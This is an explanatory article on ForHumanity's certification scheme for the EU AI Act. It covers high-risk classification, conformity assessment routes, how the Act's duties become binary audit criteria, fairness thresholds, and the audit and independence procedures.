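# ForHumanity's certification scheme for the EU AI Act

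## What the EU AI Act requires and what ForHumanity offers

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It prohibits some uses of AI, sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, and sets light requirements or none for most other systems. ForHumanity, a US non-profit, writes a certification scheme that turns the Act's requirements into audit criteria. Each criterion is a single statement that an outside auditor marks as compliant or not compliant. The scheme has one version for organisations that supply AI systems and another for those that use them.

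The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. Parliament and Council signed it on 13 June 2024, according to European Sources Online, and amended it through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), considers this the first formal set of changes to the Act. The best-known change postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Parliament and Council also rewrote parts of the rules on who falls under those duties and how conformity assessment works, so an auditor working from the 2024 text will get some of these rules wrong.

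### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6(1) of the Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, the system is a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. Second, that law requires a third-party conformity assessment of the product. Diagnostic software that counts as a medical device is a typical example.

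The 2026 amendment narrowed the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and systems that serve solely for convenience, efficiency or performance optimisation no longer count. However, if a system's failure would endanger health and safety, it is a safety component whatever the provider intended. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Osborne Clarke's redline of the whole Act, shows this exception as a new Article 6(1b).

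Annex I has two sections. Section A covers medical devices, lifts, radio equipment and similar products, and the Act's requirements apply to them directly. Section B covers vehicles, aircraft, railways and, since 2026, machinery. For these products, the sector's own law replaces nearly all of the Act. A maker of AI safety components for industrial machines therefore no longer goes through the Act's conformity assessment. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

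The other way into the high-risk class is through use. Annex III lists eight areas:

1. biometrics
2. critical infrastructure
3. education
4. employment
5. essential services, including credit scoring and public benefits
6. law enforcement
7. migration and border control
8. justice and elections

Within each area, Annex III lists particular uses, such as filtering job applications or evaluating creditworthiness. Under Article 6(3), a provider can avoid the high-risk classification by concluding that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exception. The provider makes the initial assessment itself, documents it and registers the system in an EU database.

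### Providers, deployers and their duties

The provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority in the course of its work. A software company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants is a provider, and the employer that buys the tool is a deployer. An employer that builds such a tool for its own use is both.

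A company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one becomes its provider under Article 25. The original provider must then give the new provider documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

Most of the weight falls on providers. ForHumanity's scheme translates five duties in particular:

- Risk management (Article 9): run a continuous process that finds, evaluates and reduces risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the residual risk is acceptable.
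- Data governance (Article 10): use training, validation and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and examine them for bias.
- Transparency to deployers (Article 13): supply instructions that set out the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and known risks.
- Human oversight (Article 14): design the system so that people can understand its output, override it and stop it.
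- Quality management (Article 17): keep written policies and procedures for everything from design control to incident reporting.

Articles 9, 10, 13 and 14 set requirements for the system, as do other articles on technical documentation, logging, and accuracy and cybersecurity. Article 17 covers the provider's organisation. Deployers' duties include monitoring the system in operation and, for some, assessing its impact on fundamental rights. The Act requires the provider, not the deployer, to carry out the conformity assessment.

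### The routes through conformity assessment

A conformity assessment checks whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it reaches the market. Article 43 specifies which assessment procedure applies to each kind of system.

| High-risk system | Procedure | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, areas 2 to 8 | Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Annex VI or Annex VII, at the provider's choice | The provider or a notified body |
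| Other biometric systems | Annex VII | A notified body |
| Products under Annex I, Section A | The procedure in the product law, with the Act's requirements added | As the product law provides, often a notified body |

Under internal control, the provider checks its own work without outside involvement, although a national authority can later demand proof. The provider first verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It then examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, and confirms that the design process and post-launch monitoring are consistent with that documentation. Recruitment filters, exam-monitoring software, credit scoring and tools that help officials examine asylum claims all follow this procedure.

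A notified body is an independent assessor that a member state has designated. Under Annex VII, the provider applies to a notified body of its choice and declares that it has not lodged the same application with another. The notified body assesses the quality management system and issues a reasoned decision. It also examines the technical documentation of each AI system. It can obtain full access to the training, validation and testing data where it needs them, require further tests, and run tests itself if the provider's do not satisfy it. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model and its parameters.

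If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, valid for up to four years for an Annex III system. The notified body then carries out periodic audits and must examine any change that could affect compliance. If the training data fail the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

Among Annex III systems, only biometric systems can require assessment by a notified body. Their providers may choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request, or the common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place. A provider that has applied a standard only in part must use a notified body. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

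For products under Section A of Annex I, the provider follows the procedure set out in the product law, and the assessor adds the Act's requirements to it. Since the 2026 amendment, this has expressly included an assessment of the quality management system. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip third-party assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. The manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for the system. A medical device that also falls under an Annex III use follows the medical device procedure.

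The amendment also made the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, responsible for third-party assessments of certain high-risk systems, including those built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group. In practice, this last category covers only biometric systems, because it excludes Annex I products. The Commission must entrust the assessments to notified bodies, which act on its behalf at the provider's expense.

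After a successful assessment, the provider draws up an EU declaration of conformity and keeps it for ten years. The provider is solely responsible for the declaration, even if a notified body carried out the assessment. The provider then affixes the CE marking, with the notified body's identification number if one was involved. Before launch, providers of Annex III systems must also register themselves and the system in the EU database, except that critical infrastructure systems go into national registers. The system needs a new assessment if a later change affects compliance or alters the intended purpose and was not anticipated in the original assessment.

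### ForHumanity and the model of financial audit

The law leaves the assessment of most Annex III systems to the companies that built them. ForHumanity's founder, Ryan Carrier, has argued for years against relying on this kind of self-assessment.

Carrier started ForHumanity in 2016 after 25 years in finance. In the Pondering AI interview *Auditing AI with Ryan Carrier*, he said he had worked at Standard & Poor's, the World Bank, a Wall Street trading desk and finally his own hedge fund, which had developed AI to help manage money. He said the technology industry had little of the risk management he knew from finance, and that he got scared for the future of his two young sons. ForHumanity is a public charity under US tax law, and ForHumanity Europe is an association under French law.

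Volunteers draft the criteria. ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (2023) counts over 1,500 of them. Carrier later spoke of 2,500 people from 98 countries, and ForHumanity's project page, *EU AI Act*, gives more than 2,600. These figures cover the whole pool of volunteers and don't show how many worked on the AI Act criteria or how much they contributed.

ForHumanity first wrote about independent audit of AI systems in 2017 and modelled it on financial audit. In accounting, one body writes the rules that company accounts must follow, and a separate firm checks the accounts against them. In ForHumanity's scheme, ForHumanity writes the rules, and certification bodies do the checking and issue the certificates. These bodies need a licence from ForHumanity and trained auditors on their staff. Consultants may help a company prepare, but they may not audit a client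 they have advised. National accreditation bodies oversee the certification bodies, and governments keep their authority over the law.

ForHumanity is therefore neither an auditor nor a notified body, and it does not examine AI systems or decide who passes. It does have a stake in more audits taking place, since it charges for its auditor exams and campaigns for mandatory independent audit. This conflict of interest is weaker than that of an auditor who depends on a paying client, but it is still relevant to judging ForHumanity's case for auditing.

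*Independent Audit of AI systems*, ForHumanity's short statement of its model, bases the case for it on more than 50 years of financial accounting and reporting. Ideally, governments would approve the criteria and make audits compulsory. Where they will not, Carrier wants companies to adopt the criteria voluntarily. He says companies did this with financial rules around 1973 to 1975, before the US securities regulator began to require annual and quarterly reports, but US law had required listed companies to file annual reports since the 1930s. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body that writes accounting rules but does not audit companies, did begin in 1973. It is a good precedent for separating rule-writing from auditing, but it gives little reason to expect voluntary audits to spread without a legal duty.

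### The case against self-assessment

Carrier told Pondering AI that most people in most companies want to do the right thing, but they leave compliance work half done when they get busy or the boss wants the product next week. He argues that knowing an outsider will check the work, as a teacher checks homework, makes people finish it. He adds that a regulator's fine comes after people have suffered harm, while an audit at launch can force a company to build its controls beforehand. His example is the $1.4 billion that Meta paid Texas over biometric data. He is certain that compliance would have cost far less, and guesses that it would have cost about a hundredth as much.

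Carrier illustrates the need for independence with the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which advised Enron on moving risks and costs off its balance sheet and then audited the result. The case supports ForHumanity's ban on advising and auditing the same client, but it cannot show that outside audit is enough, since Andersen was an outside auditor. Even with the ban, the company under audit still pays the auditor, which also weakens independence. The Act's own Annex VII procedure has a similar weakness, since the provider usually picks the notified body.

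Carrier's argument from finance and from how people behave under inspection is plausible, but he cites no direct evidence about AI audits, such as a comparison of audited with self-assessed systems. The Act leaves the question open. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to move systems in areas 2 to 8 of Annex III to notified-body assessment, taking into account how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

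ForHumanity began its work on the Act on 28 April 2021, a week after the Commission's proposal, and says it has analysed every version since. It offers the provider and deployer schemes to independent assurance providers, auditors and notified bodies as a way to "confirm conformity with the act". Article 43 does not list a private certification scheme among its procedures. A company with a recruitment tool can hire a certification body to audit it against ForHumanity's criteria, but the company must still carry out the Annex VI assessment and sign the declaration of conformity itself.

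## How the Act's duties become audit criteria

The Act requires results, such as "sufficiently representative" data or an acceptable residual risk. An auditor needs narrower statements that a document, record or test can prove or disprove, so ForHumanity turns each duty into tasks. A typical criterion names who must do what, which information they must use and where they must record the outcome.

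ForHumanity's *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement* contains a long set of such criteria. "AAA" stands for AI, algorithmic and autonomous, a wider class than the Act's "AI systems". The guidance is for buyers, and the binding wording for an auditee is in the catalogue of its own AI Act scheme, either provider or deployer. The guidance is still a fair indication of what the schemes require, because 16 of the 20 policies and assessments it lists come from CORE, ForHumanity's general governance scheme. According to *CORE AAA System Governance*, CORE is the prerequisite for all of ForHumanity's other schemes.

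### The parts of a criterion

Most criteria in the guidance have the same structure. They list the inputs ("in consideration of"), then the people to consult, then a named body that "shall" do something, and finally the document in which that body records its conclusion. In one criterion, the buyer's expert team considers each country where the system will operate, consults the lawyers, works out which laws apply and records them in a log, which the auditor asks to see.

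ForHumanity capitalises its defined terms and uses them as a contract does. "Relevant Legal Frameworks" stands for whatever law applies in a given place, so one criterion can serve several countries and still apply when the law changes. Some definitions contain requirements. A "Human-in-Command", for example, is an overseer who knows the system's limitations and has enough training to spot anomalies. A company that appoints someone without that training does not meet a criterion that requires a Human-in-Command, even if the criterion doesn't mention training.

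In its audit manual, ForHumanity sorts criteria by three words:

| Word | Meaning | What satisfies the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| SHALL | A requirement | Evidence that the organisation has done it |
| SHOULD | A recommendation | Evidence that the organisation has done it, or a record of the risk it accepted by not doing it and why |
| MAY | A free choice | A record of the choice, with its pros and cons |

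A company can comply with a SHOULD criterion by following the recommendation or by declining it with a written explanation. A written explanation does not excuse a breach of the Act, so ForHumanity reserves SHALL for legal and regulatory requirements and for protections of individuals that it considers non-negotiable and feasible. Anyone judging a certificate should check that the Act's duties appear as SHALL. The procurement guidance has dropped MAY and says only that an auditor evaluates a SHOULD "in context".

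Each criterion also names the type of evidence that proves it. The manual lists six:

- Contract: a signed agreement.
- Correspondence: past letters, emails or notices.
- Internal log, register or database: records whose authenticity the company can prove.
- Internal procedure manual: procedures detailed enough to show that they are current and in use. A high-level policy is not enough.
- Public disclosure document: something the company has published.
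- Physical testing: records of past events, a live demonstration or a technical test.

The certification body may replace the named type with one that gives more assurance, but not with one that gives less. The procurement guidance adds employee handbooks and diagrams to the list, and counts interviews as physical testing.

Five of the six types of evidence are documents or records, and the sixth can be one too. The guidance lists the internal procedure manual as the evidence for its criteria on risk, data, bias, human oversight and quality. This is partly because the guidance is written for buyers, whose main task is to write down what they will demand from vendors. A provider's auditor has more reason to ask for a demonstration, which the rule on stronger evidence allows.

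### Committees, top management and the Duty Designation Letter

ForHumanity requires a provider to set up two committees, although the Act requires none. The Algorithmic Risk Committee produces the Algorithmic Risk Assessment, and its members know about legal risk, bias, privacy, model validation and security. The Ethics Committee's members are trained in what ForHumanity calls algorithm ethics. They write the company's code of ethics, make judgement calls such as where to set a fairness threshold, and publish an Ethical Risk Assessment. Systems that affect children or people with disabilities may also need a specialty committee. ForHumanity's *FH Risk Management Framework* also lists a Data Management Committee and a Testing & Evaluation Committee, so a large auditee may have to staff several committees.

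Top management appoints and funds these experts. It does not need to run compliance day to day, but it is accountable for systemic failures. ForHumanity says it designed the criteria for top management "to ensure culpability".

If a small company cannot fill two committees, ForHumanity lets it hand a committee's duties to one officer, such as a chief risk officer, who must report directly to the highest level of management. The transfer requires a Duty Designation Letter, which the certification body draws up to list every criterion that passes from the committee to the officer. The board, the chief executive and the officer then sign it. The certification report should note that the arrangement carries more risk and is less mature than a committee, and the company must mention the risk in all its disclosures.

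ForHumanity prefers committees because they keep knowledge when people leave and make it harder for one person's bias or misconduct to go unnoticed. It concedes that one member can dominate a committee, or that like-minded members can turn it into an echo chamber. Through the letter, the certification body writes part of the governance that it then audits, although ForHumanity otherwise bans auditors from helping their clients prepare. The conflict of interest is small if the letter only copies criteria from the catalogue, but a careful auditor would leave the choice of officer entirely to the client.

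### The five duties

The table shows who is responsible for each duty and what the auditor will ask to see. It draws on ForHumanity's definitions, its risk process and the procurement guidance. The provider scheme may divide some tasks differently.

| Duty | Who answers for it | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Algorithmic Risk Committee, with the Ethics Committee for ethical risks | Risk log, Algorithmic Risk Assessment, Ethical Risk Assessment |
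| Data governance (Article 10) | Algorithmic Risk Committee, with the Ethics Committee for the fairness threshold | Data Management and Governance Policy, Necessity Assessment, Data Transparency Document |
| Transparency to deployers (Article 13) | Top management, with the Algorithmic Risk Committee for residual risk | Deployer's guide, statement of residual risk |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Top management and the overseers it appoints | Human Interactions Policy, Human Interactions Log, training records |
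| Quality management (Article 17) | A Quality Management Lead appointed by top management | Quality Management Policy, QMS Audit Report |

**Risk management.** Article 9 covers risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and the provider must update its analysis with what it learns after launch. *Risk Management Process* (Carrier and Narayanan, 2022) sets out ForHumanity's method, which adapts the general risk standard ISO 31000 to focus on harm to people, society and the environment. The provider looks for risks in 13 categories, from privacy and bias to human agency, and must ask outsiders as well as staff. It logs a risk with a known cause as a "risk input". A warning sign with no known cause is a "risk indicator" and counts as residual risk until someone finds the cause. The provider ranks the logged risks by severity and likelihood, then avoids, reduces, shares, transfers or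 accepts each one.

This process is looser than it looks in two places. The company sets its own scales for severity and likelihood, although it must consult outsiders about them. It can also "transfer" a risk by making a third party accountable for it, which may leave the people exposed to the risk no safer. Article 9 instead requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control what remains, and inform and where appropriate train deployers. An auditor who finds "transferred" beside a serious risk in the log should ask what the provider did to the system itself.

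Article 10, on data governance, requires a provider to state what its data are supposed to measure. ForHumanity turns this into two checks. The first covers the "Causal Hypothesis", a testable claim that one variable causes a change in another. The second covers "Construct Validity", which is how well the chosen indicators reflect something that can't be measured directly. For a CV-ranking tool, the provider would have to explain why, say, years in a previous job should predict performance in the next one. The criteria also cover rights to the data, the use of synthetic data and an Inclusivity Risk Assessment, which tests the system with extreme and unusual cases.

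ForHumanity defines representativeness more strictly than the Act. Article 10 requires the data to represent the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. ForHumanity wants the data compared with both that group and the general population. Applicants for a nursing job differ a great deal from the general population, so no dataset can closely match both, and the provider will have to explain the difference.

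A buyer following the guidance checks the vendor's tests of representativeness and of adverse impact in outcomes. The buyer also asks whether the vendor collected sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to help find bias, which the Act allows only under certain conditions. The 2024 text referred to Article 10(5) for this permission, but the amended text that Osborne Clarke published refers to Article 4a, so older checklists will cite the wrong provision.

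Article 13, on transparency, requires instructions that warn deployers of known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks. ForHumanity uses the term "residual risk", which the article does not, and defines it as "the documented sum of all unmitigated risk" in the system. Under its guidance, top management ensures that a vendor's proposal includes a statement of this risk and the guide for deployers. Carrier and Narayanan want users to see the statement so that they can make informed choices. If a CV-ranking tool scores people with career breaks lower and the provider has not found out why, an employer should learn this before buying it. "Sum" is too strong a word, though, because one provider's total is hard to compare with another's when each has chosen its own scales. ForHumanity also goes beyond Article 13, which concerns deployers, by asking for a plain-language Explainability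 Statement for the people the system affects.

Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires the provider either to build oversight measures into the system or to identify measures for the deployer to carry out. ForHumanity's criteria cover the chosen level of oversight, the training of the overseers, a log of their interventions, and a process for checking their well-being. A separate criterion on control requires that an authorised person can stop the system, that the system cannot override the stop, and that it stays off until a human restarts it.

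Overseers also have to guard against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. ForHumanity requires everyone who oversees the system to be trained in this. The training is part of an awareness curriculum that also covers ethical choices, manipulative design and disability, and takes a minimum of roughly two to three hours a year. Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, and Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers who have the necessary training, so ForHumanity is not quite right to say that the Act requires training in automation bias.

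A training record proves that someone took a course, but it is weak evidence that they now question the system's output. The EU's data protection supervisor recommends further measures, including exercises built on known failure cases, in its checklist on human intervention in automated decisions (EDPS, 2026). A draft standard from the German standards body DIN has a section on testing for automation bias as well as one on awareness. An auditor could get closer to such a test by reading the Human Interactions Log, since overseers who have approved thousands of rankings without changing any may be providing little oversight.

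Quality management is the easiest duty to audit because Article 17 itself calls for written policies, procedures and instructions. ForHumanity requires a Quality Management Lead to set objectives and controls for each area, from risk and data to incident response and decommissioning, in consultation with the people responsible for compliance and cybersecurity. The lead records in the QMS Audit Report whether the controls passed validation. The auditor can compare the report with the list in Article 17 and mark what is missing.

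### The dispute over binary criteria

In an article for SwissCognitive, Carrier promised audit rules that would be binary, measurable and unambiguous, but much of the Act is none of these. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the law firm CMS summarises Article 10 as requiring data practices "appropriate for the intended purpose". White & Case complains in its *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) that businesses are "left guessing" about terms such as "reasonably foreseeable misuse", partly because it is unclear whose intentions count. Article 3(12) settles whose intentions count by defining the intended purpose by what the provider specifies, but it does not explain what is reasonably foreseeable.

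ForHumanity's *The Rise of the Ethics Committee* (2021) calls such open wording in EU data protection law "soft law". ForHumanity's procurement guidance makes soft law part of the Ethical Risk Assessment, which the Ethics Committee writes. The committee therefore decides how to interpret vague legal terms, and the auditor checks its decisions.

In a hypothetical example, a CV-ranking tool selects 60 of 200 men (30%) and 33 of 150 women (22%). The women's selection rate is therefore 73% of the men's.

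ForHumanity defines adverse impact as a selection rate below a fairness threshold, "e.g., 70%, 80%, 90%", that the Ethics Committee sets. Taken literally, this would mean that almost any hiring tool has an adverse impact, since few employers select 70% of applicants from any group. The example therefore applies the threshold to the ratio between groups' selection rates, as in the four-fifths rule that US regulators use in employment cases.

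| Threshold | Women the tool must select to pass | Result with 33 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 32 | Passes |
| 80% | 36 | Fails |
| 90% | 41 | Fails |

Once the committee has chosen a number, the criterion is binary, and any two auditors will reach the same result. But the committee belongs to the company under audit, and its choice determines whether the tool passes. The definition also sets no minimum sample size. With groups this small, a standard test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.09, so a tool that treated men and women alike would still produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time.

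For accuracy, ForHumanity asks for tests of "Functional Correctness", which it defines as correct results "with the needed degree of precision". The auditor can check that the company set a target and met it, but the company again decides how much precision the job needs. That judgment is most of what "appropriate" accuracy means in Article 15.

ForHumanity replies that the company must document its choice and the reasons for it. Under the ForHumanity manual, decision-makers must see the pros and cons presented without bias, and the auditor looks for minutes of the debate, evidence on the trade-offs and the level of residual risk accepted. This reply is partly convincing, since a committee that picked 70% without recording why would fail. The date of the decision also matters, because Article 9 requires providers to test against thresholds they defined beforehand. If the minutes show that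 the committee settled on 70% after seeing the 73%, the auditor can object without judging the threshold itself.

If the paperwork is in order, however, nobody outside the company has to decide whether 70% is acceptable. Two providers could sell identical tools but choose different thresholds, so that one reports adverse impact and the other does not. ForHumanity also expects Ethics Committee members to support the organisation's moral framework where it differs from their own, so the committee is a weak check on a company that wants a low threshold. Under a Duty Designation Letter, a single officer could choose the threshold. The Data Transparency Document, a public report on the steps taken against bias, helps a little because critics can challenge a threshold that appears in it.

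Auditors have practical reasons to like this division of labour. BABL AI's *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools* describes criteria-based audits by ForHumanity Certified Auditors under New York City's hiring law. The firm says the approach removes ambiguity, reduces the auditors' liability, and costs less than having them do the bias assessment themselves. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which derives criteria for the same New York audits, presents an audit's result as assurance about an organisation's ability to govern its algorithms. ForHumanity's criteria can support that claim, but not the stronger claim that the algorithm is fair.

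Auditors can grade compliance instead of answering yes or no. A draft of the Responsible AI Institute's *RAI Certification* (2022) scores answers as 0, 1, 3 or 5, from "needs improvement" to "excellent". ForHumanity's result is binary, but its auditors can also report whether compliance is merely sufficient or mature. Grades give a buyer more information, but they don't remove the need for a threshold. An auditor who rates a bias policy "good" still has to decide whether 70% is acceptable.

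Where the law gives no number, the auditee chooses the threshold. Writing a number into the criterion would solve this, but ForHumanity avoids such choices because it does not want to "legislate" and thinks they belong to elected officials. A fixed threshold would be easier to defend for one use than for AI systems in general, and according to ForHumanity's *Projects* page, its employment group has already defined 62 uses of hiring tools.

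## How an audit under the scheme is carried out

An audit starts with a contract in which a company and a certification body agree on what the auditors will examine. ForHumanity's audit manual describes the procedure from the contract to the certificate. The latest version appears to be 1.5, from August 2023, which predates the final text of the Act. Individual schemes can vary some details.

Suppose that a software company wants a certificate for the CV-ranking tool it sells to employers.

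### The Target of Evaluation

ForHumanity calls the system under audit, with its stated boundaries, the Target of Evaluation. The company defines it, and the contract must state it clearly. In the manual's example, which comes from a data protection scheme, the company supplies a diagram of how personal data enter, move through and leave the system, and lists which connected systems are in or out of scope. It also identifies the AI component, the legal basis for using the data, the countries where processing happens, and any data that could act as a proxy for a protected trait.

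The result of an audit can depend on which parts of the system are in scope. The CV-ranking tool might have a parser that turns each CV into structured fields, a model that scores the fields, and a screen that shows recruiters the top 20 candidates. If only the model were in scope, the auditors could miss a parser that drops foreign qualifications. ForHumanity therefore requires the company to justify each connected system it leaves out and to define the system in a way that doesn't mislead outsiders. ForHumanity's 2026 procurement guidance also defines an AAA System as the whole application, including pre-processing and human oversight. The auditors still depend on the company to disclose every component.

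The company must then match the tool to a use. ForHumanity's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT) Use Case Definitions* (2026), a draft from January, has 14 categories, from job seeking to separation. The tool falls under "Recruiting & Hiring" as a résumé-scoring algorithm, which measures words or other features of a CV to rank, filter or classify candidates. Collecting work histories from public profiles would be a separate use, as would tracking applicants through the stages of hiring.

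Each use has its own criteria, but the draft is unclear about how many of them a provider must meet. It ties the criteria to the uses the provider has identified, yet its worked example treats all of "Recruiting and Hiring" as a single use. On that reading, the provider of a CV-ranking tool would also have to meet criteria for video interviews and security clearances. The provider should settle this with the certification body before signing.

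A use can be on the list and still be illegal, so an auditor has to check the Act's prohibitions separately. For example, one entry covers systems that infer employees' emotions from biometric data to measure workplace culture. The Act prohibits emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons, and ForHumanity's procurement guidance lists emotion recognition as prohibited.

### Choosing the schemes

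According to ForHumanity's January draft, a company can get the employment certificate only if the certification body also assures the tool under either the CORE scheme or the EU AI Act scheme. The draft suggests the other pairings but does not require them, and ForHumanity's other documents set stricter rules for some of them.

| Scheme | January 2026 draft | Other ForHumanity documents |
|---|---|---|
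| CORE | Suggested, but the company needs either this or the EU AI Act scheme | Prerequisite for all other schemes |
| EU AI Act | Suggested, but the company needs either this or CORE | No separate rule for employment tools |
| GDPR Controller | Suggested | The 2023 manual requires it alongside the AI Act scheme, especially for personal data |
| Disability Inclusion & Accessibility (EU) | Suggested | No general requirement |
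| Cybersecurity (EU) | Suggested | Some schemes require it, according to the course catalogue |

The biggest conflict concerns the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In the manual, ForHumanity calls it "nonsensical" to consider compliance with the AI Act but not the GDPR, and requires both certificates within the same 12 months. But the manual also leaves it to each scheme to specify which other certificates are required, so a company could argue that the newer draft prevails. Even so, a CV-ranking tool processes personal data, and a buyer should not assume that an employment certificate covers data protection.

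Choosing the right GDPR certificate is also difficult. The draft names the scheme for controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data. When an employer ranks its own applicants, the employer is normally the controller, and the software company is a processor acting for it. Under ForHumanity's UK scheme, however, a company that used UK residents' personal data, such as old CVs, to develop its component may need the controller certificate even if it now acts only as a processor.

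The UK scheme also requires a controller to show that any processor supplying an AI component holds its own certificate. If the EU scheme has the same rule, a controller that sends CVs to an outside language model would need the model's supplier to be certified. Few software companies could persuade a large supplier to be audited.

### Who may carry out the audit

The certification body needs a licence from ForHumanity and, where national law requires it, accreditation. Its ForHumanity Certified Auditors take a foundation course and a course on the scheme they will audit. They need 70% on the quizzes to sit a supervised, closed-book exam, and after passing it they must keep up with changes in the law.

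The auditors of the CV-ranking tool should hold two qualifications. ForHumanity's course catalogue lists a five-week employment course, but only people who are already certified auditors for CORE or the EU AI Act receive auditor status from it. Everyone else gets an "expert certificate", which does not entitle them to audit. The company should ask for the auditors' names and check both qualifications.

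These requirements test knowledge of the criteria better than skill at auditing. The 2023 manual mentions university degrees and apprenticeships with experienced auditors only as possible future requirements, so someone could qualify without having worked on an audit. Accreditation could partly make up for this, since national accreditation bodies check whether a firm has enough skilled people for the job.

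### From the plan to the report

The certification body writes a certification plan and confirms it with the company at an opening meeting. The plan records the Target of Evaluation, the applicable law, the company's role as provider or deployer, the evidence the auditors expect and the dates of any physical tests. In the plan, the certification body also confirms that it is authorised and impartial, and lists the access the auditors need to sites and networks. The company can still object at this stage if the plan lists the wrong evidence.

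The auditors then check each criterion in turn. They look for the minutes of a decision and for proof that the company acted on it. If the risk log shows that the tool scores applicants with career breaks lower, the auditors look for a record of the change to the tool and signs that someone monitored the result. ForHumanity does not accept a risk that the company found but left alone. To judge whether evidence is sufficient, the auditors can use ForHumanity's Body of Knowledge, a collection of templates, thresholds and common mistakes. It is guidance only, so two auditors can still disagree.

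ForHumanity allows "no feedback loop" between auditor and company during the audit. The auditor may list what is missing but may not help fix it. The company can hire a separate adviser, called a pre-audit service provider, for that help. The adviser also needs a ForHumanity licence if the work is meant to satisfy the criteria. The auditor, unlike the adviser, is liable for a false assertion of compliance.

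At the closing meeting, the certification body presents its report and issues either a certificate or a letter of non-compliance. The report lists the scope, the software and hardware versions inspected, the inspection dates, any departures from the plan and, if the company failed, its deficiencies. It includes a grade for the maturity of compliance only if the contract requires one. The certification body keeps a copy for seven years, or for the period the law requires.

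The audit report has a private version for the company and a public one, whose contents depend on what the law requires. The AI Act does not require a company to publish the report of a voluntary private audit, so the public version may contain very little information for an employer. An employer considering the CV-ranking tool should ask for the private version, or at least for the scope, the software version and the recommendations the company declined.

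The certification mark is even weaker evidence. ForHumanity's *Authored work acceptable use standards* allow audited companies, audit firms, advisers and members who promote its principles to use the logo. The logo must show which of these groups the user belongs to and come with a disclaimer that it is not an endorsement of the product.

### Validity, warning and withdrawal

A certificate lasts 12 months unless the law sets another period. If ForHumanity changes the criteria in the meantime, the company has until its next annual audit to adapt. A significant change to the tool's scope, nature, context or purpose requires an updated certificate. A takeover, a complaint, a regulator's intervention or a concern raised by ForHumanity may also require recertification.

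The certification body can warn the company or withdraw the certificate. A warning states the remedy and a deadline, and the company may lose the certificate if it misses the deadline.

| Event | Ground for a warning | Ground for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence, failed monitoring or a breach of agreed thresholds | Yes | Yes |
| Drift from the certified purpose, or a reported data breach | Yes | Yes |
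| Misuse of the mark or breach of the certification contract | Yes | If the company does not remedy it |
| Fraud or misrepresentation in the evidence | When an investigation begins | Yes |
| Regulatory action or a successful lawsuit over the system | Not listed | Yes |
| Material change in governance or controls | Not listed | Yes |

After the audit, the certification body can, at its discretion, warn the company or withdraw its certification if the tool no longer meets a threshold the company set. For example, it can do so if the company's Ethics Committee set the fairness threshold at 70% and women's selection rate later falls from 73% to 68% of men's. It must tell the company why it withdrew the certification, but the manual does not require it to notify the employers who use the tool. Their contracts with the software company should require the company to tell them.

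A company or its certification body can appeal to ForHumanity's executive team if it thinks a criterion is wrong. The executive director answers and may first consult a small committee of ForHumanity Fellows, its senior volunteers. They consider the interests of humanity and the ability of the company and the certification body to reduce their own risks. The result of a successful appeal lasts one year, and ForHumanity alone decides whether to extend it.

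This procedure covers the wording or suspension of a criterion. A company that accepts the criterion but disputes the auditor's finding must use the dispute process in the certification report. The manual gives a rejected job applicant no right of appeal.

### Independence of the auditors and of ForHumanity

ForHumanity's ban on advising and auditing the same client lasts 12 months. A firm also may not sell an audit client any other service. ForHumanity bases this on the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but its rule is stricter because the Act bans only particular services and lets auditors sell some others if the client's audit committee approves.

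The 12-month limit would still allow a firm to write the company's risk procedures, wait a little over a year and then audit them while they are in use. Bucheli's *ForHumanity Certified Auditors (FHCA) Code of Ethics*, which ForHumanity's Ethics Committee drafted while he was its chair, partly prevents this by requiring auditors to withdraw if they helped to create the work under audit, however long ago. But the code binds only individuals, so the firm could send a colleague who did not work on the procedures.

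The international standard ISO/IEC 42006 sets similar rules for firms that certify AI management systems. The *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from NABCB, India's accreditation board for certification bodies, includes a ban on company-specific consultancy but allows general, publicly available information. ForHumanity's manual is less consistent because it bans extra services yet permits certification bodies to give "compliance guidance" when criteria change. A careful certification body would tell the company what has changed and leave any further guidance to an adviser.

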